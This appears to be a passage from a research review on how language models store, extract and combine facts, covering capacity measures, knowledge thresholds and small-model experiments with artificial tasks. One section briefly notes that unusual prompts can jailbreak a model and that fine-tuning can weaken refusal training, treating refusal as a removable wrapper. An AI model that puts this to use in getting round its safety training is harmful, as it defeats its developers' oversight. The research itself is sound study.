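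This asymmetry matches the results in web-trained models. The model needed the new fact about Nadia only for the first step, and it had learned about Scala, which it needed for the second, in pretraining. In the fully synthetic condition, both steps required new facts, and all of the held-out questions were of the kind that the small transformer also got wrong. If this explanation is right, models should also fail when the first step uses a known fact and the second a new one, but Balesni and colleagues tested only the opposite order.

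Zhang, Wang and colleagues traced the problem to how the transformer's layers divide the work. In a two-step question, the lower layers identify the linking entity, which corresponds to Hay, and the upper layers have to look up a fact about it. But when the model learns a single fact, the lower layers already find the answer and the upper layers only pass it on, so the upper layers aren't trained to look facts up. Training them on the same single facts, supplied in the model's internal form, substantially improved accuracy on the failing questions.

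Putting the facts in the right layers may not be enough for a model to answer two-step questions. Balesni and colleagues had Llama learn the first facts in its lower layers and the second facts in higher ones, and it still failed. We would expect this if the form of the linking entity matters as well as its position, because the model still learned the second facts from text that contained the entity's name.

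It is less clear why models don't have this problem with facts from ordinary pretraining. Web text often refers to people and things indirectly, for example by calling Scala "the language he designed", and this may give a model practice at using what it knows about Scala when the name is absent. A model doesn't get that practice from a handful of question templates about an invented person.

### How a model can seem to combine facts

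Models can falsely seem to succeed at two-step questions when the beginning and end of a chain appear together in training. Balesni and colleagues put the facts about Russ and Hay in the same training document, and Llama then answered some of the two-step questions correctly. They describe this as combining facts, but they also suggest that "Russ" came to predict "Showing" directly because the two appeared together. If so, the model could answer without using Hay as the link.

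The same thing can happen with real facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues use the example of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States. Plenty of text mentions Johansson and the United States together for other reasons, so a model could get this right without knowing her birth year or anything about the Olympics. They therefore exclude questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

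Small experiments can also succeed because many train the model to predict only the answer, whereas language models learn to predict every token. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, designed transformers that pass their text through the same layers twice. Trained only on answers, two of the three versions answered almost every two-step question whose linking entity had never appeared in a two-step training example. When the models had to predict every token, their accuracy on these questions rose and then declined, although the models could still recall both facts. A standard transformer answered almost none of these questions.

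### Two-step questions at the frontier

On questions about real facts, current models do much better than chance. Greenblatt wrote questions that link facts by number, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Few texts are likely to mention Tesla and radon together, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-step questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro 60%. On three-step questions, they scored 3.9%, 7% and 34%.

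Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro got these scores with prompts that ended by counting from 1 to 300, which gave the models more computation before they answered. Without the counting, Opus 4 scored 17% and Gemini 3 Pro 46% on two-step questions. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns thinking off. Greenblatt counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but admits a small chance that some reasoning stayed hidden. That possibility does not affect the improvement from GPT-4 to Opus 4.

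In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) obtained similar results with open models. They asked questions that link two or more facts, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, and used only chains in which the model could supply each fact separately. Without writing out any reasoning first, the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models correctly answered 37 to 64% of two-step questions, and at most 12% once a chain had four steps. When the prompt stated the facts, they answered every two-step question correctly. Detkov and colleagues excluded chains whose first and last items are directly linked in Wikidata. But an article about *Jaws* may still give Steven Spielberg's birth year, so shortcuts could account for some of the correct answers.

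Small size may explain part of the earlier failure. Allen-Zhu recently found that latent two-step reasoning barely emerged in models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens of general text. An experiment well below that scale could therefore miss an ability that appears in larger models, even if it used only natural facts.

Two-step performance may also depend on how well a model knows the facts. When Greenblatt limited the questions to facts that seemed more prominent, Opus 4's two-step score rose from 31% to 52%, although Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. For Opus 4, at least, the failure with invented facts may be a better guide to how it handles obscure facts than prominent ones. A direct test would be to plant new facts throughout a large model's pretraining, in varied contexts, and then ask two-step questions that need those facts for the second step.

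## Storage capacity when facts are mixed with web text

A model can only extract, reverse or combine facts it has stored. Storage was rarely a problem in the biography experiments, because the models trained on little besides biographies. In a frontier model's training data, each fact competes for the model's capacity with trillions of tokens of other text, so the model may fail to store facts it would easily have learned in isolation.

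### Counting bits

Allen-Zhu and Li measured storage in bits. One bit answers a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so picking one city out of 200 takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. Since they drew the attributes of their invented people at random and independently, the descriptions can't be compressed, and the bits for each attribute add up. The table shows the number of bits for one person in a group of 100,000.

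| Item | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 67,200 | 16.0 |
| City of birth | 200 | 7.6 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Major | 100 | 6.6 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.0 |
| Name | 160 million | 10.6 |

The total is about 58 bits per person. The place of work adds nothing because it follows from the employer. Specifying one name out of 160 million would take about 27 bits, but the model only has to store which 100,000 names occur, not their order. This reduces the name's contribution to log₂(160,000,000 / 100,000), or 10.6 bits per person.

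A trained model usually knows some facts only partly, so the measure subtracts what is missing. The number of bits stored per parameter is

R = [N log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P

where N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names, S₀ the number of possible combinations of attributes, and P the number of parameters. The model's loss is p₁ on a name and p₂ on all of a person's attributes together. If the model is certain of every attribute, p₂ is zero and each person contributes the full 47.6 bits for attributes. If it only guesses, e^p₂ equals S₀ and the attributes contribute nothing. The loss on other words, such as "spent her early years in", doesn't count.

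Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100. No model stored more than 2.3 bits per parameter, and depth and width made little difference. Compressing each parameter to 8 bits after training did not reduce capacity, but compressing it to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

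Rewording the biographies did not use up extra capacity. Models stored slightly more when every exposure had a new wording and sentence order than when each person had one fixed biography, probably because memorizing the fixed sentences used some capacity. Developers who train on 40 rewritten versions of a text therefore do not need a model 40 times as large.

### Spare capacity in the extraction experiment

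The facts about the 100,000 people in the extraction experiment total about 5.8 million bits, at 58 bits per person. A model with 124 million parameters can hold about 248 million bits at 2 bits per parameter, so it had roughly forty times the capacity it needed to store them.

That margin is somewhat generous. Allen-Zhu and Li leave out the parameters for tokens that never occur in the biographies. Counted that way, the model has 88 million parameters and the margin falls to about thirty times. The model also had about 540 exposures to each fact rather than 1,000. But even at 1 bit per parameter, it could have held 15 times as much as it had to learn, so lack of capacity can't explain why it failed to answer questions.

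Large models have far less capacity per token of training text than the model in the extraction experiment. As an example of current practice, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, cite an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 2 bits per parameter, that model can store about a thousandth of a bit per token. The model in the extraction experiment could store about 34 bits per token of its biographies.

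So much spare capacity may have made the extraction failure worse. A model that can memorize every biography separately has little need to store facts more economically. Morris and colleagues mention a theory that models begin to generalize when they run out of capacity, because they then have to share information between examples. It is unclear whether a shortage of capacity would also make facts easier to extract, because Allen-Zhu and Li's extraction tests on models near full capacity used varied biographies, which are extractable anyway.

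### Why other measurements give a different constant

Morris and colleagues arrived at a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random strings of 64 tokens, each token drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Every token therefore carries 11 bits, and there are no patterns to learn. They define the amount memorized as

mem(x, θ) = H(x) − H(x | θ)

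where H(x) is the number of bits needed to write down the data x, and H(x | θ) is the number still needed with the help of the model θ. As they added more strings, the amount memorized rose and then leveled off. The highest level is the model's capacity.

This is consistent with the figure of 2 bits, because the two experiments count different things. In a random string, every token the model memorizes adds to the total. A biography model must also use parameters to learn the sentence templates and to produce the right city after any of about 50 wordings, and neither adds to the total.

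Which parameters researchers count can matter even more. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained tiny one-layer models on up to 49,920 random facts, with careful tuning and as many as 40,000 exposures. Each person or thing had its own token. On the larger datasets, the models stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure. But in the largest case, 99% of the parameters were in the table that represents the vocabulary, which researchers often leave out when they report a model's size. Without that table, only 4,617 parameters remain, and the same facts come to about 150 bits per parameter.

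The 2-bit figure is therefore at best a rough guide to a frontier model's capacity. It is also hard to check, because nobody knows how many bits of fact a model's web training text contained.

Allen-Zhu and Li's comparison of mixture-of-experts models with ordinary ones has held up better. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. In the biography tests, one such model used 8.8% of its parameters per token, yet an ordinary model with the same total number stored only 1.3 times as much. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested open-weight models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters on facts of varying obscurity. Among mixtures of experts, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, and parameters used per token explained 41%.

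### Text that never repeats

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested what happens when useful facts make up only part of the training text. One eighth of the tokens came from biographies containing the useful facts. The rest came from a pool of biographies of 100 million other people, most of which appeared once or not at all. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, but the model stored 20 times less of this information than a model trained only on the useful biographies.

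More exposures made up for most of the loss. Compared with a model that had 100 exposures and no other text, the model trained on mixed text stored 3 times less after 300 exposures and 1.3 times less after 1,000. When the added text described only 1,000 people over and over, it did not reduce the amount stored.

Putting the same special token in front of every useful biography also reduced the loss of capacity, from 20-fold to 2-fold at 100 exposures. With 300 exposures, the loss disappeared. The researchers conclude that adding the name of the website, such as wikipedia.org, to each document would help a model learn more from good sources without being told which ones are good.

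The 20-fold loss is probably too pessimistic for web text, where useful and useless pages can look different. An online shop's product list, for example, doesn't look like an encyclopedia article. In the experiment, the useless biographies looked exactly like the useful ones, so without the marker, nothing in the text indicated which people would come up again.

Tests on web text support the advice about website names, but the benefit is much smaller. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the site's address before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model matched the average benchmark score of a standard model trained on 50% more text. Its average was 1 percentage point higher than that of a standard model trained on the same amount of text, but its score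 on the knowledge test MMLU was only 0.2 points higher, so most of the gain came from tests of other abilities.

The benefit of a marker also depends on what it distinguishes. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with full web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them. Quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) likewise found a benefit only from fine-grained labels. The single token in the biography experiment was a very coarse label, but it probably worked so well because it perfectly separated facts that would appear again from facts that would not.

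### Thresholds in model size and mixing ratio

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, replaced the useless biographies with real web text. They trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on a mixture of FineWeb-Edu and invented biographies, changing the wording and sentence order each time a biography appeared. They tested memorization by having the models complete sentences from the biographies.

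The table shows how well a model with 70 million parameters did after training on 32 billion tokens that included biographies of 320,000 people. The mixing ratio is the share of tokens that came from the biographies. Guessing would score about 0.4%.

| Mixing ratio | Correct completions |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Up to a ratio of 25%, the model learned almost nothing about any of the 320,000 people. With the ratio fixed, accuracy also stayed near zero until the models passed a certain size, then quickly rose above 60%.

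The model had enough capacity to store the biographies. They contain about 18 million bits, and 70 million parameters could hold about 140 million at 2 bits each. The real margin is smaller, because many of the parameters in such a small model represent its vocabulary. However, the same model learned most of the biographies at higher mixing ratios.

Longer training didn't help either. Gu and colleagues kept the ratio at 20% and trained the model on 16 times as many tokens, but its accuracy stayed near zero after about 3,000 exposures to each biography. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments without web text, 1,000 exposures were enough to fill a model to capacity. As the ratio fell, the amount of training needed to reach 40% accuracy at first grew in proportion, then at least exponentially. The model might still learn the biographies eventually, but not in any practical amount of time.

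### The knapsack argument

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by comparing the model to someone packing a knapsack with limited space, who does best by choosing the items with the most value for their size. For the model, the value of storing something is how much that reduces the average loss over the whole training text.

Suppose biographies make up a share r of the text, and a fraction p of the predictions in them depends on a particular fact. Storing one bit of that fact reduces the average loss by r·p. All the facts in the biographies appear equally often, so each additional bit reduces the loss by the same amount until the model has stored every fact.

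Web text has diminishing returns. The first bits go to common words and grammar, which help with almost every prediction, and later bits go to ever rarer patterns. In practice, the loss on web text falls roughly as a power of the model's capacity M:

F(M) = C + A·M^(−α)

where C, A and α are constants. Differentiating this and multiplying by the web text's share of the mixture shows that one more bit spent on web text reduces the average loss by (1 − r)·A·α / M^(α+1). A small model can still reduce its loss a lot by learning more about ordinary language, so the biographies aren't worth the space. As the model grows, the value of another bit for web text falls until it equals the value of a bit for the biographies:

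r·p = (1 − r)·A·α / M^(α+1)

The product r·p is the frequency f of a single fact in the whole mixture. If biographies are only a small share of the text, 1 − r is close to 1. Since A and α are constants, the lowest frequency at which a fact is worth storing is

f_threshold ~ 1 / M^(α+1)

The theorem about model size describes an ideal learner that makes the best possible use of its capacity. Below a threshold capacity, this learner stores nothing about the facts and can only guess. Above the threshold, the extra capacity goes to the facts until the learner has stored them all, which happens when its capacity exceeds the threshold by the total number of bits in the facts. If that total is small compared with the model's capacity, the change looks sudden.

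The formula uses a fact's share of the text rather than its number of exposures, which explains why 3,000 exposures helped so little. It also implies that adding more web text to a training run can push a fact below the threshold, even if the fact appears as often as before.

The proof assumes that the biographies and the web text share no information, and that training makes the best use of the model's capacity. Real training only approximates this. Still, Morris and colleagues saw a similar shift when they trained small models on varying amounts of real web text. Once the text exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorized less about individual passages and got better at predicting new ones.

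### Rarer facts in larger models

To test the formula, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 invented people into 100 groups, some of which appeared much more often than others, and made their biographies 1% of the training text. For each model size, they looked for the frequency at which accuracy fell below 80%. This threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power of 1.152, so a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer.

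The theory had predicted an exponent of 1.283, based on how quickly the loss on web text fell with model size. This is fairly close to the measured exponent, but the two give increasingly different estimates for larger models. With the measured exponent, a model a hundred times larger could learn facts about 200 times rarer, compared with about 370 times rarer with the predicted one.

Gu and colleagues also looked for the relationship in three families of web-trained models, Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2, using questions from PopQA. Since they couldn't count how often each fact appeared in the training data, they used Wikipedia page views instead. For each model, they estimated the lowest popularity at which it still answered 60% of questions correctly. As the theory predicts, this threshold fell with model size roughly along a straight line on logarithmic scales, but the slope differed between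 families.

A single line also fitted 30 models from several families reasonably well and predicted the results for another family, OLMo. But the fit is loose enough that when Gu and colleagues used it to estimate the size of GPT-4, their estimate ranged from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion parameters. Answering PopQA questions also requires recall as well as storage. Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models store most of the rare Wikipedia facts they can't recall, so the threshold in large models may be partly a threshold for recall.

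Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found a trend in the same direction for a different kind of fact, scholarly references. They asked models to list references on 24 topics and checked whether the works existed. The papers that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Across models, a tenfold increase in size lowered the median by a factor of about 2.2. This is far less than 14, but the two figures measure different things. Citations are only a rough guide to how often a paper appears in training data, and each model chose which papers to list, so the median does not show the most obscure paper it knew.

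The improvement was also gradual. The share of references that were fully correct rose from 30% for Llama with 8 billion parameters to 63% with 70 billion and 72% with 405 billion. Many of the others combined a real paper with a wrong year or journal.

Gu and colleagues expect results on real data to change more smoothly than in their experiment. Wikipedia contains simple facts about people as well as scientific theories, and these may have very different thresholds. Each fact might still have its own threshold, but an average over many facts would not show a sudden jump.

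Li's results show how this could happen. His questions fall into seven levels of obscurity, and he describes accuracy at each level as an S-shaped curve that rises at a different model size. The average of the seven curves is nearly a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Across 93 open-weight models, the overall score rose in roughly this way. The smooth rise is compatible with sharp thresholds for individual facts, but also with gradual learning of each one.

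At least one apparent threshold also occurs in natural pretraining, though for learning a skill rather than storing facts. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never learned the correct way to compare two entities. A 13-billion-parameter model learned it after about a trillion tokens, and a 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion. Four models are too few to locate a threshold precisely, but the result suggests that such jumps are not limited to invented data.

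### Learning more by leaving facts out

If a model's ability to learn a fact depends on that fact's share of the text, removing some facts should help the model learn the rest. Gu and colleagues tested this with a 410-million-parameter model and a mixing ratio of 20%. They started with biographies of 1.28 million people and removed some at random. The table gives the model's accuracy on all 1.28 million, including the removed ones.

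| People in the training text | Correct completions |
|---|---|
| 1,280,000 | 0.4% |
| 800,000 | 1.2% |
| 720,000 | 39.8% |
| 640,000 | 37.5% |
| 320,000 | 23.5% |

With a quarter of the people included, the model learned almost everything about them, so its score came close to the maximum of 25%. With 720,000 people, it learned far more in total than with everyone included, but with 800,000 it failed almost completely.

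Removing people increases the number of exposures to each remaining biography, but this doesn't explain the result. The model had roughly 100 exposures to each biography when trained on 640,000 people, whereas its accuracy on all 1.28 million stayed near zero even after a longer run with about 200 exposures to each.

These models were trained from scratch, but the same thing happened in continued pretraining. Gu and colleagues took a partly trained model with a billion parameters and trained it on another 64 billion tokens, 20% of them from biographies of 2.56 million invented people. The model learned nothing about these people. When they removed half of the people from the training data, the model scored 33% on the full set. When they instead raised the share of biographies to 40%, the model got worse at ordinary text so quickly that they stopped the run early, with a score of 4.7%.

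They also tried real biographies, using the opening paragraphs of about 275,000 Wikipedia articles, each paraphrased ten times. At a mixing ratio of 10%, a 410-million-parameter model learned about four times as many birth dates when they removed half of the people from the dataset. Adding compact lines with only a name, birth date and occupation worked even better. The model learned about four times as many facts when these lines roughly doubled the frequency of each fact, and about 20 times as many when they tripled it. We would expect such disproportionate gains near a threshold. However, the model had probably trained on some of these articles before, because its original training data included Wikipedia.

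This suggests another reason rewriting pretraining data might help. The fact lists and condensed passages in Nvidia's data state more facts per token than ordinary prose, so they may lift some facts above the threshold even if the new wording doesn't make those facts easier to extract.

### How small models mislead about storage

Experiments on small models trained only on facts make storage look easier than it is for models trained on web text. By the rule of 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. A model trained only on facts for long enough may be able to store that much. In a web-trained model, other text takes up much of the same capacity, and the rarest facts are the first to be left out. The rule estimates a model's total capacity and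 does little to predict which facts it will store.

Results from small models trained on a mixture with web text are misleading in the opposite direction, because these models can fail completely on facts that a larger model would learn from the same data. If the measured exponent holds over that range, a model with 7 billion parameters could learn facts about 200 times rarer than one with 70 million could. A developer who tests a new source of facts on a small model could therefore wrongly conclude that the source is useless. The score may give no sign that a larger model would do better, because it stays near guessing until the model reaches the threshold size.

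Larger models still have this problem to some extent. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size that Smith and colleagues tested, has 1.6 trillion parameters. Its references scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with just 32 works in the index they used.

Thresholds also complicate tests of extraction. A small web-trained model may get a rare fact wrong because the fact fell below the threshold, so researchers first have to check that the model has memorized it.

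## Skills learned from artificial languages and puzzles

Pretraining gives a model skills as well as facts. Researchers can control how much practice a model gets at a skill by inventing a language or puzzle and training a small model on it from scratch. These experiments suggest that fine-tuning usually hides a skill rather than erasing it. They have also led to predictions about which designs work best in larger models, and one researcher has tested some of these predictions in models with up to 8 billion parameters trained on web text.

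### Hidden skills in grammar models

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained models with about 3 million parameters on strings of the letters a, b and c. The strings came from an artificial grammar, a set of rules that expand a starting symbol step by step until only letters remain. Each string had an instruction in front of it, such as to count how often "a" occurs in the last 40 positions.

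Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the models only to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, they gave every string exactly one more b than a, so a model could get the right answer by counting a, as before, and adding one. Models whose pretraining had rarely included counting b tended to use this shortcut, and they gave wrong answers when the pattern didn't hold. Models whose pretraining had included plenty of it learned the task properly, as long as some of the fine-tuning examples broke the pattern.

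A probe could still read the number of a's from the activations of the models that took the shortcut, even though these models seemed to have lost the ability to count a's. When fine-tuning had used a small learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons improved their counting of a's. Jain and colleagues call such a small, local change on top of an intact skill a "wrapper".

A wrapper can depend on how the instruction is worded. In another experiment, three different instruction tokens all meant "count", but two of them had only ever appeared with the letter *a*. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the model to count *b* using the third token. The model could then no longer count *a* when given that token, but it still counted *a* perfectly when given either of the other two, provided that pretraining had included enough examples of counting *b*. They compare this to jailbreaking, where an unusual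 prompt gets a model to do something that its developers trained it to refuse.

They also measured how quickly the models recovered the skill when trained to count *a* again. Models that had often practiced counting *b* in pretraining needed 100 to 1,000 steps, and those that had rarely practiced it needed about 3,000. A comparison model that had learned to count *b* but never *a* needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. The fastest recoveries are strong evidence that the skill was still there. The difference between 3,000 and 4,500 steps is much weaker evidence, and it comes from the models that seemed to have lost the most.

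Fine-tuning can also destroy a skill. Jain and colleagues used a program to compute the weights of some transformers, so they knew exactly how the models counted. After they fine-tuned these models at a very high learning rate, retraining at a low rate did not restore the ability to count. Developers usually fine-tune at low learning rates, so such losses may be rare in practice.

### The check on simple stories

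Counting letters is very different from using ordinary language, so Jain and colleagues repeated the test with 91-million-parameter models trained on children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models learned to include features on request, such as a plot twist. The researchers fine-tuned them in three ways to stop writing twists, then retrained them on stories with twists. A control model had seen no stories with twists in pretraining.

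After 30 steps of retraining, 44 to 88% of the fine-tuned models' stories contained a twist, compared with 31% of the control's. But before retraining, the models whose fine-tuning had only left out stories with twists still put a twist in 44 or 69% of their stories, depending on the learning rate.

The fairest comparison is with models that also trained on requests for a twist followed by stories without one, which reduced their twist rate to 12%, the same as the control's. After 300 steps of retraining, these models had twist rates of 69% and 81%, while the control was at 44%. By 3,000 steps, the control had also reached 81%. The earlier training therefore gave the models a short head start. The percentages also fluctuate between measurements, so small differences mean little.

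For evidence from more realistic settings, Jain and colleagues cite work such as Qi and colleagues' *Fine-tuning aligned language models compromises safety* (2023), on how further fine-tuning can weaken a model's training to refuse harmful requests. We would expect this if refusal were a wrapper around abilities from pretraining. But the small experiments are informative because they include a comparison with a similar model that never learned the skill, and tests on web-trained models usually lack this control. Without it, researchers can't tell how much of the speed of fine-tuning comes from recovering an old skill and how much from learning an easy one.

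Fine-tuning could not bring out memorized facts in the biography experiment, but this does not conflict with the wrapper result, because the two sets of models had practiced different things. The grammar models had already counted the letter "a" on request, so retraining only had to restore that skill. The biography models that failed had mostly never learned to recall an employer from a name alone.

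### Five artificial tasks and a new layer

Artificial tasks can also help researchers choose between architectures, the ways of arranging a model's layers. In Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2025), Allen-Zhu used five such tasks to compare architectures in small models, most of them with fewer than 100 million parameters.

The Depo task tests how many links a model can follow before answering. Allen-Zhu gives the model a list of links in random order, such as C→A, B→D, D→C and A→B. To find the third item after A, the model has to go from A to B to D to C and answer "C" without writing down B or D. In the real task, the lists have up to 375 items and the questions require up to 8 steps. Another version has shorter lists, longer item names and up to 16 steps.

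The Mano task combines stored knowledge with calculation. An expression such as "+ × 13 20 − 15 2" means (13 × 20) + (15 − 2), which is 273, and the answer is the remainder after dividing by 23, which is 20. The model has to memorize the result of each operation for every pair of numbers from 0 to 22, then combine up to 16 operations without writing out intermediate results. The other three tasks are listing everything that an item depends on, storing invented biographies, and producing text that follows an artificial grammar.

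These tasks led Allen-Zhu to what he calls Canon layers, after the musical form in which voices repeat a melody at fixed delays. In a transformer, only attention moves information between tokens, even when a token needs something from its immediate neighbor. A Canon layer mixes in the three preceding tokens directly:

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀ ⊙ hₜ + w₁ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + w₂ ⊙ hₜ₋₂ + w₃ ⊙ hₜ₋₃

Here hₜ is the model's internal vector for the token at position t, the w's are vectors of learned weights, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Canon layers can go in up to four places in each transformer block, and they add less than half a percent to the number of parameters.

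Canon layers produced large gains on the artificial tasks. A standard transformer answered almost no four-step Depo questions correctly, but with Canon layers it answered more than half of the eight-step questions correctly.

Saving some attention layers can't explain such a difference, because in some runs the models learned one-step questions at nearly the same speed with or without Canon layers. Adding Canon layers to only the first block also gave just a small part of the gain. Allen-Zhu's explanation is that models learn one-step questions first, then two-step questions, and so on. To learn a longer chain, the model has to adjust how its lower layers represent earlier tokens, and Canon layers give those adjustments a short path. He expects that a standard transformer could eventually reach similar accuracy with unlimited training. The experiments therefore compare how quickly models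 learn a skill and don't show that some models can't learn it.

Allen-Zhu also tested three linear models: gated linear attention (GLA), Gated DeltaNet (GDN) and Mamba2. These compress the preceding text into a fixed-size memory, whereas a transformer can access every earlier token. With Canon layers, the linear models stored about 40% more facts per parameter than transformers but could follow only a quarter to half as many links.

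Most of these differences disappeared in ordinary pretraining. Allen-Zhu trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, a typical scale for university research. Changing the random seed moved some benchmark scores by 2 to 4 points, and the gains from Canon layers were generally smaller.

### Predictions and outcomes at up to 8 billion parameters

For Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters from scratch on one to two trillion tokens of Nvidia's rewritten web data. He trained each design at two or three learning rates. He released the results in 2025 and finished the paper in 2026. The table lists his predictions from the small models and his account of the results.

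| Prediction from artificial tasks | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, 1 to 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | No clear gain | Yes, in every matched comparison |
| With Canon layers, transformers handle long inputs better if only a quarter of each attention head's dimensions encode position | Yes | Yes, for the two changes together |
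| Canon layers help GLA most, then GDN, then Mamba2 | Not visible | Yes, in almost every case |
| With Canon layers, GLA matches GDN and beats Mamba2 | Matches, but within the noise | Yes |
| A cheaper output gate improves GLA and GDN | Not visible | Yes, in unpublished runs |
| Linear models are poor at retrieving facts from the prompt | Yes, but less convincingly | Yes |
| Linear models learn multi-step reasoning more slowly than transformers | All models fail | No model reliably beats guessing |

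The results supported the first prediction. Across the four combinations of size and training length, Canon layers raised the transformers' average score on 13 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.5 points, and their score on the knowledge test MMLU by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The version with Canon layers scored higher in all eight comparisons at the same learning rate. If Canon layers made no difference and the comparisons were independent, that would happen about once in 256 tries.

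Allen-Zhu also calculated how much training the new layers saved:

saving = 1 − t_C / T

where T is the number of tokens used to train the standard model, and t_C is the number after which the model with Canon layers first reached the standard model's final MMLU score. The saving was about 28% at 8 billion parameters. The earlier runs with 100 billion tokens had therefore missed a useful improvement. Part 4.2 used better data as well as more of it, and Allen-Zhu can't say which made the improvement visible.

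The transformers with Canon layers also encoded position in only a quarter of each attention head's dimensions, while the standard ones used all of them. The runs don't separate the two changes, so the gains can be attributed only to the combination. This matters most for the second prediction, because Part 4.2 has no large transformer with Canon layers and full position encoding for comparison.

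The ranking in the third row is less secure. Canon layers were predicted to help GLA most and Mamba2 least, but at 3 billion parameters they raised the average benchmark score by 1.2 points for both, and by only 0.5 points for GDN. The benchmark averages at the other two sizes follow the predicted order, as does training loss at every size.

For the fourth row, GLA and GDN with Canon layers scored within 0.3 points of each other at every size, and their training losses were almost the same. But GDN still led by one point on MMLU at 8 billion parameters. The result suggests that GDN's more complex memory update helped mostly by making nearby tokens easier to use.

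### Retrieval and two-step questions in the prompt

Standard benchmarks did not reveal the linear models' weakness at retrieval. With Canon layers, GLA and GDN averaged slightly higher than the best transformers across 13 benchmarks. Allen-Zhu then gave each model five sentences stating people's birth years, mixed with unrelated text from Wikipedia, and asked for one of the years. With 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, both 8-billion-parameter transformers answered more than 97% of the questions correctly, while the best linear model of that size answered 68.2% correctly. Without the unrelated text, every model scored at least 99%.

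The two-step test adds one link. The prompt gives three people's birth years and lists three other people, each born in the same year as one of the first three. For example, if Ann was born in 1987 and Bob was born in the same year as Ann, the model has to give Bob's birth year immediately, without mentioning Ann. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time.

Almost every model scored within 5 percentage points of chance. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, and they lost most of that advantage when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text. A score of 50% could mean that the model solved a quarter of the questions and guessed the rest, or that it learned to rule out one of the three years without following the link. Changing the wording or adding worked examples made little difference.

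This test is easier in one respect than the two-step questions about Nadia's favorite programming language or Tesla's age at death, because the model doesn't have to recall any facts, so the failure is surprising. The much larger models that Detkov and colleagues tested didn't fail this way. But those models had also gone through later training stages, whereas Allen-Zhu tested his models straight after pretraining, so it's unclear from this comparison whether size, more pretraining or the later stages made the difference.

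### Whether artificial tasks measure better

Allen-Zhu at first judged the artificial tasks against real pretraining, but for comparing architectures he now leans toward judging real pretraining against the artificial tasks. An experiment can compare two designs on a skill only if at least one of them learns it, because models that are all guessing get about the same score. Nobody can afford to give every design a real pretraining run large enough to teach two-step reasoning, and he expects that such a run would still fail to teach three-step reasoning. Artificial training data can include enough examples of each difficulty for small models to learn the skill, at a hundredth to a thousandth of the cost per run.

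A failure to find a difference can mean that the experiment was too weak. For example, a researcher who had stopped training at 100 billion tokens might have discarded Canon layers. The same caution applies to other null results from small web-trained models, including those on fact extraction.

The artificial tasks may separate two designs clearly, but they show only which design learns those tasks faster. Only a test on real pretraining can show whether the advantage carries over. The last row of the table is therefore a prediction that nobody has yet tested successfully, and the fact that large models failed the test is not evidence for it. If we used the artificial tasks to decide what large models would have shown, we would be assuming that the advantage carries over.

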